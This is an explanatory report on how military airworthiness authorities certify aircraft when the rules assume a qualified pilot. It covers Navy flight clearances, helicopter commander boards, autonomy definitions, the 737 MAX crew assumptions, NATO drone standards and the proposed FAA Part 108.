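# Certifying autonomous military aircraft as safe to fly when the rules assume a qualified pilot

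## What a flight clearance certifies and what it leaves to the pilot

An aircraft is airworthy if its design and condition make it safe to fly within stated limits. Before a military aircraft flies, an airworthiness authority issues a safety-of-flight clearance, or flight clearance, which is a formal statement that the aircraft is safe to fly in a given configuration and within given limits on speed, weight, weather and so on. The engineers responsible for that statement assume that a qualified pilot will be in the cockpit or, for an uncrewed aircraft, that a qualified operator will control or supervise it from a control station. That person makes the decisions and is accountable for the flight.

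The fullest public account of what happens when nobody fills the pilot's role is *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020), a doctoral dissertation by a serving US naval officer. It compares how the Navy approves aircraft with how it approves pilots. Autopilots cause no difficulty for either process because a pilot is still in charge, even when a modern airliner goes from take-off to touchdown without the pilot moving a control. Costello found no approved route to a clearance for an aircraft that chooses its own landing site with nobody supervising.

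### Who certifies a military aircraft

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil regulator, certifies private and commercial aircraft but has almost no authority over the Navy's. *Non-POR UAS Brief* (2023), a Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) briefing for units that want to fly drones from outside its main programmes, describes this division. A government aircraft in US airspace is on a public operation. The FAA directs it in traffic but has no other jurisdiction over it, and the agency that flies it certifies it. Outside US airspace, the same aircraft counts as a state aircraft. The state is responsible for its airworthiness, and the State Department or its foreign equivalent authorises the use of the airspace.

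Whether an operation is civil or public depends more on how the aircraft is used than on who owns it. The USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness defines a civil operation as one that stays fully within the aircraft's FAA certificate and the civil operating rules. A contractor's jet can meet that definition while working for the military. But if the jet flies for the Navy with an added pod that the certificate does not cover, the operation is public and the Navy has to clear it.

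Apart from the law, armed forces have practical reasons to keep the decision. They need standards that a civil regulator has little use for, such as those for releasing a bomb from a wing, and they sometimes need to fly before all the evidence is in. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023), which reports on a two-day summit of certification specialists in June 2021, describes civil certification as a matter of compliance. If a developer has not done the work that the rules require for safety-critical software, the aircraft may not get a certificate. In the US military system, the appropriate official can accept the risk of the same shortfall. That freedom will matter for autonomous aircraft because there is not yet a complete set of standards for them.

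The civil and military systems borrow from each other. NAVAIR can base a clearance for a converted airliner on its FAA type certificate, and where the Navy's configuration and use match the civil ones, naval specialists do not repeat the engineering assessment. Borrowing is harder for more unusual aircraft. *Above and Beyond* (Navarro, 2026) works out a possible route to a Navy clearance for the Airlander 10, a foreign-designed hybrid airship. Much of the problem was aligning civil and military standards for a kind of aircraft for which the Navy had not had a programme in 62 years.

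In the Navy, the authority to sign flight clearances belongs to the commander of NAVAIR. The airworthiness manual (NAVAIR, 2016) delegates the daily work to one office, AIR-4.0P, which issues clearances for all Navy and Marine Corps aircraft, partly through officials it authorizes at other sites. The manual was based on edition F of NAVAIRINST 13034.1. Edition G had replaced edition F by February 2023, and the commander still delegated the authority to the airworthiness office.

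The Air Force works under its own instruction, DAFI 62-601. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024), a guidance memorandum that amends that instruction, requires an approval from the department itself before an aircraft's first flight for the service. The USAF Airworthiness Office writes the detailed direction for issuing and rescinding these approvals, which include the military flight release. Authority to sign can be delegated well down the hierarchy. Under a temporary amendment to the Air Force Test Center's *Airworthiness* (2020), one delegated official at the centre issues the release for a modification that complies with MIL-HDBK-516C, the airworthiness criteria handbook shared by all three services. If the modification fails any section of the handbook, that official drafts the release and a second official must approve it.

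Army Regulation 70-62, *Airworthiness of Aircraft Systems*, governs airworthiness for the Army, and Costello and Adams list its 2016 edition. It applies broadly, because the definition of Army aircraft in AcqNotes' *Airworthiness Certification*, a reference page on defence procurement, includes borrowed and leased aircraft as well as those the Army owns. At a higher level, Department of Defense Directive 5030.61 covers all three services and requires an airworthiness authority or its delegate to issue the approval.

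Britain's Military Aviation Authority, part of the Ministry of Defence, arranges its rules differently. The *Notice of authorised amendments (NAA) reference table* (2023), a running list of changes to those rules, has entries from 2026 for a certificate of design (RA 5103), the approval of military design organisations (RA 5850) and a military permit to fly a development aircraft (RA 5880, by then in its twelfth issue). The subpart letters match those of the European civil rules on aircraft design, so British engineers who know one set will find the other's headings familiar. The American services' documents show less civil influence, but in both countries the defence establishment makes the decision.

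### How the Navy builds a clearance

NAVAIR's engineers assess both airworthiness and safety of flight. The manual defines airworthiness as the ability of a particular configuration to safely attain, sustain and terminate flight within approved limits. Safety of flight means that the flight stays within accepted limits for injury, death and property damage. An uncrewed aircraft can do badly on airworthiness and still pass on safety of flight. NAVAIR therefore allows uncrewed aircraft to have a lower level of inherent airworthiness and a higher probability of catastrophic failure. This makes sense for an unreliable drone over an empty test range, where a crash would cost money but hurt nobody. If the evidence supports safety of flight but leaves questions about airworthiness, NAVAIR can still issue a clearance once the risks are recorded and mitigated. Somebody else then makes the operational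 decision whether to fly.

The team that wants the clearance first negotiates with the technical area experts, each of whom has authority over one engineering field, and they agree in writing on the data the experts will need. Nobody can foresee every property of a new system, so NAVAIR expects the agreement to change as the work goes on. The experts then review the certification evidence in their own fields. According to Costello, this evidence (the Navy calls the pieces "artifacts") is sometimes a specialist's opinion, sometimes a detailed engineering analysis, and often a large body of data on how the system performs. Each expert approves one portion of the clearance and identifies the risks that remain in it. The appropriate authority accepts those risks, and the fleet or test unit that will fly the aircraft must concur on the high and serious ones. AIR-4.0P combines the portions into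 one clearance for the whole aircraft.

Costello asked naval officials which experts would have to sign off if a large helicopter were to pick its own landing spot. They named eight: two for avionics, one each for software, flight controls, handling, overall system safety and how people work with the system, and the class desk, the engineering office responsible for the aircraft type. The list is sensible for a machine, but nobody on it is responsible for judging a pilot's decisions, because until now that has been someone else's job.

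A flight clearance is either interim or permanent. NAVAIR issues an interim clearance for a new aircraft type, a non-standard configuration or flight outside the approved limits, and it lapses on a stated date or when stated conditions are met. Test programmes routinely fly under interim clearances, though the fleet can also get one for a temporary need. NASA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed in 2006, and the Navy's X-47 programme showed again in 2015, that an uncrewed aircraft can take fuel from a tanker with little human interaction. Costello and Adams point out that both demonstrations took place under interim clearances and that certification officials imposed several extra precautions. A successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an authority would clear the same function for general use.

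A permanent clearance consists of the aircraft's manuals. The main volume, known as NATOPS (after the Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization programme), contains the operating procedures, limitations and training requirements. A companion volume covers weapons and avionics. Because these manuals make up the clearance, the office that issues clearances is also, according to NAVAIR, the release authority for every change to NATOPS.

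The Navy's lasting approval of an aircraft is therefore a set of manuals for its crew. Even for drones, according to the 2023 briefing, the clearance sets strict limits and includes warnings, cautions and notes that describe the remaining risk so that the operator can decide what to do. A printed caution about gusts near buildings reduces risk only if someone reads it, remembers it on the day and notices the buildings. Without a person to act on it, every such note must become either a limit that software enforces or a risk that an official knowingly accepts.

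NAVAIR also states that a clearance does not authorise anyone to operate the aircraft, nor does it assign or authorise aircrews and operators. It does not guarantee that the system will perform its intended function either. These limits made sense when a separate process, run by different people, dealt with the crew.

### How the Navy qualifies a helicopter aircraft commander

For that second process, Costello used the example of the helicopter aircraft commander, the pilot in command of a naval helicopter with two pilots. A new pilot spends about 36 months in a squadron and has to earn the designation there.

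The candidate first qualifies as second pilot. This requires proficiency in ground handling, normal and emergency flying, navigation, night tactics and instrument flight. The emergencies include autorotation, which is bringing the helicopter down without engine power. The candidate must also take examinations on subjects from weight and balance to first aid and search-and-rescue procedures, hold a current instrument rating, and complete a standard evaluation in the particular model. The candidate then flies the commander's syllabus, a series of flights that runs from simple navigation to complicated tactical events.

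A candidate needs at least 500 total flight hours, including 150 in rotary-wing aircraft, plus any hours in the class and model that the commanding officer or a higher authority requires. A superior can waive the minimums for a pilot of demonstrated ability if the unit's mission requires it. The candidate must also show the ability to command and train a crew and, if the job involves it, the leadership to run a detached unit.

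The candidate then faces an oral board. Costello sat in on three, for candidates from two squadrons. Each lasted about two hours, typically with the squadron's second in command as the senior member and four or five department heads who heavily outranked the candidate, an imbalance intended to add stress. One junior officer asked questions with answers to memorise, such as the oil pressure limits at a given engine speed, while the department heads asked about situations. A search-and-rescue squadron leaned towards logistics and rescue, and a maritime strike squadron towards decisions critical to the mission. The questions also varied with each officer's own experience. The commanding officer of another squadron liked to pose a problem with no right answer, a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery.

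If the senior member is confident in the candidate, he or she recommends the qualification. The commanding officer then decides whether to grant it, which means deciding whether to trust the candidate's judgement when things do not go as planned. Pilots of single-seat jets take a different path, without the board, but a commanding officer must still come to trust them, typically within two and a half years in the squadron.

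Costello calls the aircraft process "engineering based" and the pilot process a matter of trust, which is a useful contrast but a bit too simple. The aircraft process also relies on trust, since an expert's opinion can count as evidence and an official has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Pilots, too, must meet hard requirements for logged hours, written examinations and check flights. A firmer difference is that the aircraft process assesses a configuration of hardware and software against limits that engineers wrote down beforehand, while the pilot process assesses a person, mostly for how that person will behave in situations nobody wrote down.

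The Navy keeps the same division for uncrewed aircraft. Its operators have their own levels of qualification, the highest of which meets or exceeds the knowledge requirements for an FAA commercial licence with an instrument rating. For smaller drones, the officer who has custody of the aircraft appoints the operators in writing. Costello notes that the air vehicle operator of the MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed naval helicopter, is ultimately responsible for its safe operation.

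If the operator is removed as well, the second process has nobody to examine. The aircraft loses both the judgement that the board was looking for and the person who would have answered for a bad decision. More engineering evidence of the usual kind does not obviously replace either. When Costello put the idea to squadron leaders, they thought a helicopter could be programmed to do simple tasks but hesitated to believe that it could perform like a qualified commander in an unplanned situation. They agreed that such aircraft were the future, and were glad that nobody was asking them to sign for one. Because these views came from a handful of officers in one community of one navy, in 2020 or before, they are a poor guide to what a machine can do now, but they are quite good evidence of what a commanding officer thinks he is certifying.

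### Automated, autonomous, deterministic

The terms for these machines cause trouble, so the 2021 summit began by adopting common definitions from an industry standard (ASTM F3060-20). An automated function carries out predetermined responses without human action, such as holding an altitude or flying a published approach. An autonomous function has authority, delegated by a human, to work out a new, unplanned course of action from what it senses of its surroundings.

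The Fire Scout illustrates the difference between automation and autonomy. If it loses its data link, it flies to a pre-planned point and lands without evaluating the site, which is automation. A helicopter that scanned the site, detected a truck on it and chose another field would be exercising autonomy.

Three further terms describe the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot perform its function until the human acts. A human on the loop can guide or override a system that otherwise runs by itself. A human out of the loop cannot intervene. Autonomy is a separate matter, though people often treat "out of the loop" as another name for it. By these definitions, a Fire Scout without its link has its operator out of the loop while it does something wholly automated. Conversely, Costello and Adams note that designers can give an autonomous function a human monitor with the power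 to override it. For its exercise, the summit chose to assume no human in or on the loop, which is the hardest case for certification.

The standard account of the last term, determinism, is wrong, or at least conflates several ideas. Costello and Adams describe deterministic behaviour as rule-based, with one known output for each input. They write that automated functions are deterministic, while autonomous functions are "typically non-deterministic", meaning that a single input can produce several outputs and nobody can predict the exact behaviour from the input conditions.

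Consider the summit's own example, a neural network that takes camera images and locates the drogue, the basket on the end of a tanker's refuelling hose. Training the network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that govern how it turns an image into a position. Once the developers freeze the weights $w$, the network is an ordinary mathematical function,

$$y = f(x, w),$$

where $x$ is the image and $y$ the estimated position. Give it the same image a thousand times, on hardware that does the arithmetic in the same order, and it returns the same position a thousand times. That is as repeatable as any autopilot. Nor does it help to say, as Costello and Adams do, that non-deterministic systems rely on observation to influence the output. An altitude hold relies on observation as well, of the altimeter.

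On a charitable reading, two flights that match a tester's description of the input, such as "drogue twenty metres ahead, light rain", can produce different responses because the camera delivers different numbers on each flight. The tester's description leaves out these differences in the input.

Engineers cannot predict a neural network's output for an image that nobody has tested. Even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has $256^{10{,}000}$ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of them are visual static that no camera will ever record, but the ones that could occur are still far too many to test, and nobody can define exactly which ones they are. An engineer who has tested an altitude hold at 10,000 and 20,000 feet and understands the physics can predict with some confidence what it will do at 15,000. A neural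 network does not automatically support this kind of inference, because two images that look identical to a person can produce quite different outputs.

Costello's earlier definition in the dissertation fits this better than the later one. It calls a vehicle deterministic if it performs "a known behavior" for a known input condition. A frozen network's behaviour on an unfamiliar image is fixed but not known. On this reading, "deterministic" describes what the engineers know, so a system could become deterministic through proper analysis, without any change to the software. The dissertation also argues that certification must allow non-deterministic behaviour because designers cannot anticipate every situation. That premise is right, but it shows only that the system must respond sensibly to inputs its designers never listed, which a perfectly repeatable function can do.

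Some systems are unrepeatable. Certain route planners, including the rapidly exploring random trees that Costello discusses, build a path by sampling random points, so two runs from the same start can differ unless the developer fixes the sequence of random numbers. Parallel processors can finish their calculations in a different order from run to run and round the results differently. A network that keeps learning in service changes its own weights, and Costello asks how officials could still trust software that has changed since they examined it. Developers can design out most of this variation, and they have good reason to, because engineers can reproduce a failure and check a repair in a repeatable system.

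Costello and Adams observe that current airworthiness criteria generally assume deterministic behaviour. This assumption is useful because it lets an expert test a limited number of conditions and infer what will happen in the rest. A frozen network is deterministic, but the expert still cannot make that inference, so freezing the network does not solve the problem. In 2015, a working group of US military research and test organisations listed unpredictable environments and "state-space explosion", meaning more possible situations than anyone can check, among the challenges of verifying autonomous systems.

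Human pilots are less repeatable than a frozen neural network. The same lieutenant may answer the same scenario differently on two mornings, and no commanding officer could predict either answer exactly. The Navy still certifies the lieutenant after a two-hour board that samples a few situations. The officers on the board extrapolate to thousands of others using what they know about pilots, having been through the same training and made some of the same mistakes. They have no comparable experience of how a neural network goes wrong.

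## Finding where the rules rely on a pilot

To certify an aircraft with no pilot in charge, a team first needs to know everything the rules expect a pilot to do. The rules do not list these duties in one place, so the team must read them paragraph by paragraph and mark each point that depends on a human.

Searching the rules for "pilot", "crew" and "operator" is a start, but many of the results won't matter. Airworthiness rules mention people either because people need protection or because the design relies on them, and only the second kind is a problem for an autonomous aircraft. *Certified Category UAS*, a chapter of design rules from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), drops a protective requirement, the emergency locator transmitter, because a crashed uncrewed aircraft has no survivors to find. It is stricter about weapons, where the developer of an uncrewed aircraft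 cannot show compliance by relying on anything that an on-board pilot would normally notice or do. When engineers judged the risk for a crewed aircraft, they may have counted on the pilot to see that a bomb had failed to drop, or to feel it strike the aircraft on the way out.

A word search also misses some places where the rules rely on a pilot. DASA warns that engine standards for crewed aircraft may implicitly rely on the crew to observe something and act on it, and that several navigation standards assume a pilot is on board. Adjectives often show this reliance. If a warning has to be "intelligible" or a fault "recognisable", somebody has to understand the warning or recognise the fault.

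For each marked place, the team should suppose that nobody is there and ask whether the flight becomes more dangerous. If it does, they should write down what the person would have perceived, decided or done, how quickly, and what the designer did not have to build into the aircraft as a result. For example, the rule on cockpit alerts for US airliners is section 25.1322 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), which contains the US aviation rules. It requires alerts to let the crew identify a fault and work out the right action, and to be easy to detect and understand even when several go off together. The entry for this rule would read roughly: "A person diagnoses the fault and chooses the response within seconds or minutes, so the aircraft only has to give a warning."

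The marked passages fall into three groups: rules that name the person responsible for the flight, design rules that rely on the crew to deal with a failure, and rules for uncrewed aircraft, which mostly transfer both duties to an operator on the ground. It helps to separate responsibility from action because an authority can assign responsibility by signing a document, but engineers have to build a replacement for anything the crew would have done.

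### Who answers for the flight

The definition in 14 CFR 1.1 gives the pilot in command final authority and responsibility for the operation and safety of the flight. Somebody must have designated that person, before or during the flight, and he or she must hold the appropriate ratings. Section 91.3 repeats the central point as an operating rule. Its current text, in the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. (The eCFR is the government's continuously updated online copy of the federal rules.)

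Section 91.3 also lets the pilot break the other operating rules as far as an emergency requires. *Who's the Boss*, a column from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, describes this as permission given in advance. This permission is hard to transfer to a machine. A pilot with a fire on board can decide on the spot to cross a restricted area to reach the nearest runway. The developer of an autonomous aircraft has to decide beforehand which rules the software may break, under what conditions and by how much, and an official has to approve the list.

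US law does not always place all responsibility on one pilot. According to the eCFR, Part 91, which contains section 91.3, largely does not apply to small drones flown under Part 107, although Part 107 has its own remote pilot in command. Airlines have long shared responsibility with their pilots. Under the airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the company holding the operating certificate is responsible for operational control, while the pilot in command is responsible in flight for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and aeroplane.

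International law treats an aircraft without a pilot as an exception. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, forbids pilotless aircraft from flying over another state's territory without that state's special authorisation. States must also control such flights so that they do not endanger civil aircraft. Article 3 mostly excludes military aircraft from the treaty, but requires states to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for their military ones. In practice, an air force that ignores civil expectations has less access to airspace. DASA notes that military drones without comparable navigation performance may face airspace restrictions and roundabout routes.

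The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that administers the convention, divides uncrewed aircraft into those that a person flies from a remote station and autonomous aircraft, which do not allow a pilot to intervene in managing the flight. ICAO has concentrated on fitting remotely piloted aircraft into civil airspace and left autonomous ones for later. Because the distinction depends on whether a human can intervene, not on who makes the decisions, a developer has to read "autonomous" in an ICAO document as "human out of the loop". A helicopter that picks its own landing site would count as remotely piloted if a remote pilot were watching and could override it. A simple drone that flies a fixed route would count as autonomous if nobody could intervene, even though its software decides nothing.

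The general flight rules for US naval aircraft are in CNAF M-3710.7, a manual issued by the Commander, Naval Air Forces. They make the pilot in command responsible for the safe and orderly flight of the aircraft and the well-being of its crew, even if someone else on board has a higher rank. When weather or anything else threatens the aircraft, the pilot in command also decides whether to start or continue the mission, unless a higher authority who knows the mission has ordered otherwise.

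The standard foreword to the NATOPS flight manuals cautions that the manual is no substitute for sound judgement, and that compound emergencies, bad weather or danger to other people may require the crew to modify the procedures. These manuals are the Navy's permanent flight clearance, so the clearance itself instructs the crew to depart from it when they judge it necessary. This is perhaps the most important mark on the list, because an engineer cannot turn "use sound judgement" into a requirement without first deciding what sound judgement would be in each kind of case.

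Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023, replacing the 2012 original), will turn up in any search for human judgement, but it should come off the list because it governs the use of force and does not grant airworthiness. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A weapon-carrying drone could pass every review under the directive and still lack clearance to fly. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so an unarmed cargo helicopter that chooses its own landing site needs a flight clearance but no review under 3000.09.

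### Design rules that count on the crew

14 CFR 25.1309 is the general US safety rule for airliner systems. Under it, the manufacturer lists the ways a system can fail, classifies each failure by its effect and shows that the more serious failures are suitably rare. Under FAA guidance, a "major" failure, which adds to the crew's workload or reduces their control, should be remote, meaning no more than about one in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure should be extremely improbable, meaning no more than about one in a billion flight hours.

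When engineers classify a failure by the severity of its effect, they assume the pilot will catch it if a competent pilot can be expected to. A failure that would otherwise destroy the aircraft can then be classified as major, and the hardware that causes it is allowed to fail up to 10,000 times as often.

It is easier to see what this concession is worth in symbols. Suppose that a failure occurs $f$ times per flight hour, that it leads to a crash unless the crew respond correctly, and that they fail to do so with probability $m$. The rate of crashes from this cause is

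$$c = f \times m.$$

If the assessment assumes a correct response, then $m = 0$ and the calculated crash rate is zero however large $f$ is. Suppose instead that the failure just meets the limit for a major failure, with $f = 10^{-5}$, and that one crew in a hundred gets the response wrong. The crash rate is then $10^{-7}$, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet that limit, crews could get no more than one response in 10,000 wrong.

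The rules set conditions on the assumption. Until 2024, paragraph (c) of section 25.1309 required warnings that enabled the crew to take corrective action, and required controls and warnings to be designed to minimise crew errors. Section 25.672 requires that the crew be able to make the initial response to certain failures of an automatic control system without exceptional skill or strength. These conditions are sensible, but they describe an imagined pilot, and the assessment becomes less reliable the more real pilots differ from that description.

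The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule of 27 August 2024, revised section 25.1309 and related rules to standardise the criteria for these assessments. Three days later, the FAA (2024) issued new guidance in advisory circular 25.1309-1B. Much of the revision aligned the FAA's rules with those of Europe, whose regulator had adopted the recommended changes to its version of the rule in October 2003. The revised paragraph (c) still requires the aircraft to give the flight crew the information they need to take corrective action in time.

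The US military counterpart is MIL-HDBK-516C, published in December 2014. It lists criteria, most of them beginning with "Verify that", and each programme selects and adapts those that suit its aircraft. The sections to search first are section 6, on flight technology, which includes stability, control and flying qualities, and section 9, on crew systems. The flying qualities criteria rely on the pilot in a way that is easy to overlook, because much of the usual evidence is test pilots' ratings of how hard the aircraft is to fly. An aircraft with no pilot still has to be controllable, but it can't be rated this way.

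Mistakes are also likely when the team selects criteria. A programme for an uncrewed aircraft can reasonably mark a cockpit lighting requirement "not applicable", but treating the rest of the crew chapter the same way can remove safeguards along with the equipment. The instrument that the light shone on, for example, may have been there so that a pilot could notice falling oil pressure and shut down an engine. The team should delete a crew requirement only after finding out what the crew used the equipment for.

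### The 737 MAX and the pilots Boeing assumed

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when real pilots differ from the pilot assumed in the safety assessment. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), makes the details public.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. In some conditions, they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. Among other changes, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the adjustable horizontal part of the tail. As first delivered, MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of the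 two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation at full strength, within the normal range of flight, as major. It checked the rating with pilots in an engineering simulator, where engineers moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the load on the column and watch the nose go down. Boeing wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause, so nobody simulated a faulty sensor. On a real flight, a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up alerts that the airspeed and altitude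 readings disagree. A real crew would therefore have had to deal with several problems at once, some of them misleading, instead of the one clear problem the simulator pilots had.

Boeing told the NTSB that, in line with FAA guidance, its assessment relied on assumptions, including four about the crew. Flight recorder data from three flights with a faulty sensor provide a rough check on those four. The flights were Lion Air 610, which crashed in October 2018, that aircraft's previous flight, which had a different crew, and Ethiopian Airlines 302, which crashed in March 2019.

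| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The crew readily recognise an uncommanded movement and override it with normal use of the controls, without a special procedure. | The earlier Lion Air crew countered several movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. |
| Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength. | Ethiopian 302 remained out of trim, and its crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. |
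| The pilot acts at once to relieve heavy control forces, for instance by re-trimming. | The Lion Air 610 crew countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the whole of the last few. The Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first. |
| The crew follow the procedure they have memorised. | Neither accident crew began the runaway stabilizer procedure at the first movement. The Ethiopian crew appear to have cut off the electric trim later and then restored it. |

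The earlier Lion Air crew also cut off the trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. They then flew to their destination, trimming by hand. One crew of the three saved the aircraft, but the NTSB concluded that none of them had responded as Boeing assumed. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often crews would fail, especially since investigators examined them because two had ended in crashes. But they do show that correct action could not safely be taken for granted. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, likewise described a gap between the certification assumptions and what crews actually experienced when faced with many alarms.

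Because of this rating, Boeing only had to show that the supporting systems met the standard for a major hazard. If the assessment had allowed for a confused crew, it would have had to include the possibility that one bad sensor could lead to a crash. The FAA's fail-safe design concept does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, and it criticised the method of safety assessment more than Boeing. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, but gave no clear direction on how to allow for several alerts at once. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no methods existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Three were to require Boeing to reassess the MAX with all the possible alerts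 included, require the same for every other US-certificated airliner, and notify foreign regulators. The other four were to develop ways to validate assumptions about pilots, write them into the rules, set standards for systems that direct a crew to the most urgent action, and require manufacturers to fit such systems.

MCAS was itself an automatic function that did the wrong thing on false information, and on one of the three flights everyone survived because of the crew. With nobody on board and no other change, the same fault would presumably have ended all three flights in a crash. The case therefore does not by itself justify removing the pilot, but it does support a demand for evidence. If software takes over the crew's part, the developer has to show how often it recognises the fault and responds correctly, which amounts to measuring $m$. Developers of autonomous aircraft then have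 to prove something that manufacturers of crewed aircraft could assume. They may find that unfair, but after the MAX the better remedy is to ask for more evidence about crews.

### Moving the cockpit to the ground

The main international standard for large military drones is NATO's *STANAG 4671*, first published in 2009. It covers fixed-wing aircraft of 150 to 20,000 kg that regularly fly in airspace shared with other traffic. It adapts the European civil rules for small aeroplanes, CS-23, and keeps their paragraph numbers where possible. A table at the front shows where the other paragraphs went. The paragraph on the pilot compartment became one about the control station on the ground, and those on cockpit controls, cockpit voice recorders and the minimum flight crew moved to the same chapter.

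The standard defines a "designated UAV operator", who has overall responsibility for the operation and safety of the system, as the equivalent of the pilot in command of a crewed aircraft. It also assumes that the design lets the crew command and control the aircraft in every phase of flight, including emergencies, with specific exceptions such as flight after the loss of the data link.

The standard does not cover drones that a pilot normally has to fly by hand with a stick or control box. It also does not cover "non-deterministic flight", meaning flight whose profile nobody has determined in advance or in which the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do.

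NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements*, published on 2 April 2019, repeats the exclusion almost word for word. A standards catalogue listed it as the most current version in July 2026. A military authority cannot use this standard alone to certify an aircraft that is allowed to choose a new course.

The wording avoids the usual confusion about determinism. NATO's test is whether the crew can predict the aircraft's actions, not whether those actions are repeatable. Even a frozen neural network would be excluded if the operator could not tell what it was about to do. In principle, a developer could make an aircraft more predictable without changing its decision software, by having it display its intended route a minute ahead. But the flight profile would still not be pre-determined, so the aircraft would remain outside the standard.

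Two definitions in the first edition could mislead anyone who searches by keyword. The standard allows some "autonomous" behaviour, which it defines as carrying out predefined processes without the crew having to start them or intervene. This report calls that automation. The definition of a catastrophic failure is a bigger problem. It includes uncontrolled flight that could kill someone, and it counts flight outside the pre-planned or contingency profiles and areas as uncontrolled. An aircraft that chooses its own route around a storm might be doing what its designers intended, but under this definition an assessor could still have grounds to treat a fault that produced the same track as catastrophic. The developer and the authority would have to rewrite the definition before they could classify any failures of the decision function.

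NATO expects national authorities to deal with the excluded matters through other forms of approval, adding conditions where needed. DASA, for example, accepts the third edition of the standard for its certified category, which covers drones that may fly over populated areas. If a design is capable of non-deterministic operation, the applicant must identify suitable design requirements and propose them for approval. These requirements need to cover only unpredictable behaviour that could directly harm airworthiness, and DASA considers what air traffic controllers can predict as well as what the remote pilot can. This narrows the problem, but the applicant must still develop the requirements from scratch. Even for ordinary drones, DASA noted that the standard lacked a proven safety record as of about 2021 because designers and authorities had not used it much.

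British rules are similar. NATO's drafters worked from the Ministry of Defence's design standard for uncrewed aircraft, Defence Standard 00-970 Part 9, among other documents. The Military Aviation Authority sorts these aircraft by risk into open, specific and certified categories, much as the European civil rules do, and calls them all remotely piloted air systems, so a remote pilot is part of the definition. A British developer whose aircraft has no remote pilot, like an Australian one, has to agree with the regulator on how to fill the gap.

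### Whether the reasons for a pilot hold up

The pilot appears in so many rules partly for historical reasons. When diplomats signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, almost every aircraft had a pilot, and the law gave pilots a status that AOPA compares to the command authority of captains in the days of sail. A ship's captain was out of contact with the owner for months, so someone on board needed complete authority. Pilots now talk to controllers and company dispatchers throughout the flight, so this history is a weak reason to keep the rules. But old rules often reflect lessons from past accidents, and a drafter who removes the pilot from a rule may remove one of those lessons without noticing.

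Accountability is a better reason. If a flight goes wrong, a court or commander needs to find the person who made the decision, and knowing this gives that person a motive to decide carefully. A pilot on board has an even stronger motive. But the accountable person doesn't have to fly the aircraft. Airline rules already make a company answerable for operational control, and military commanders answer for much that their subordinates do out of sight. The accountable party does need the means to influence the outcome. Naming an operator who can neither predict nor interrupt the flight would formally satisfy the rule and provide someone to blame, but it would not make anyone safer.

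The strongest reason is that pilots cope with events nobody planned for. The earlier Lion Air crew safely landed an aircraft with a fault that the assessment had not represented properly. Costello reports that, in flight tests, an autonomous helicopter system completed its task under controlled conditions but failed to do so in conditions its designers had not anticipated, the kind in which a pilot uses judgement. This was one system, tested no later than 2020, and newer ones may do better.

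The 2002 study by the FAA and industry found that human performance was still the dominant factor in accidents, which advocates of autonomy can fairly cite. But accident statistics record the occasions when people failed. When a crew notices something odd and deals with it, often nobody writes a report, so the number of accidents that pilots prevent is largely unknown. Removing the pilot to eliminate human error also removes this unrecorded protection, and a developer has to show that the system makes up for it. This reason for relying on a pilot therefore still justifies requiring the ability to notice and handle unexpected problems, but it does not settle whether a human has to provide that ability.

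### A civil rule with no pilot for each aircraft

In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules that separate these functions. Part 108 would govern drones that fly beyond the operator's sight for work such as parcel delivery, farming and inspecting power lines. Most commercial drones need an individual waiver for such flights under the existing Part 107, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the proposal would replace these waivers and exemptions with performance-based rules for low-altitude flight. It would not allow drones to carry people.

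The important change in the proposed Part 108 is that it makes the operating organisation responsible for safety. AirData, a drone software company, summarises Part 107 as written for individual remote pilots and Part 108 as written for organisations, with the weight limit rising from 55 to 1,320 pounds. The organisation would appoint an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who oversee flights and can intervene. Individual aircraft would not need their own pilots in command, so one coordinator could watch several drones flying themselves, which would be hard to allow under any rule built around section 91.3.

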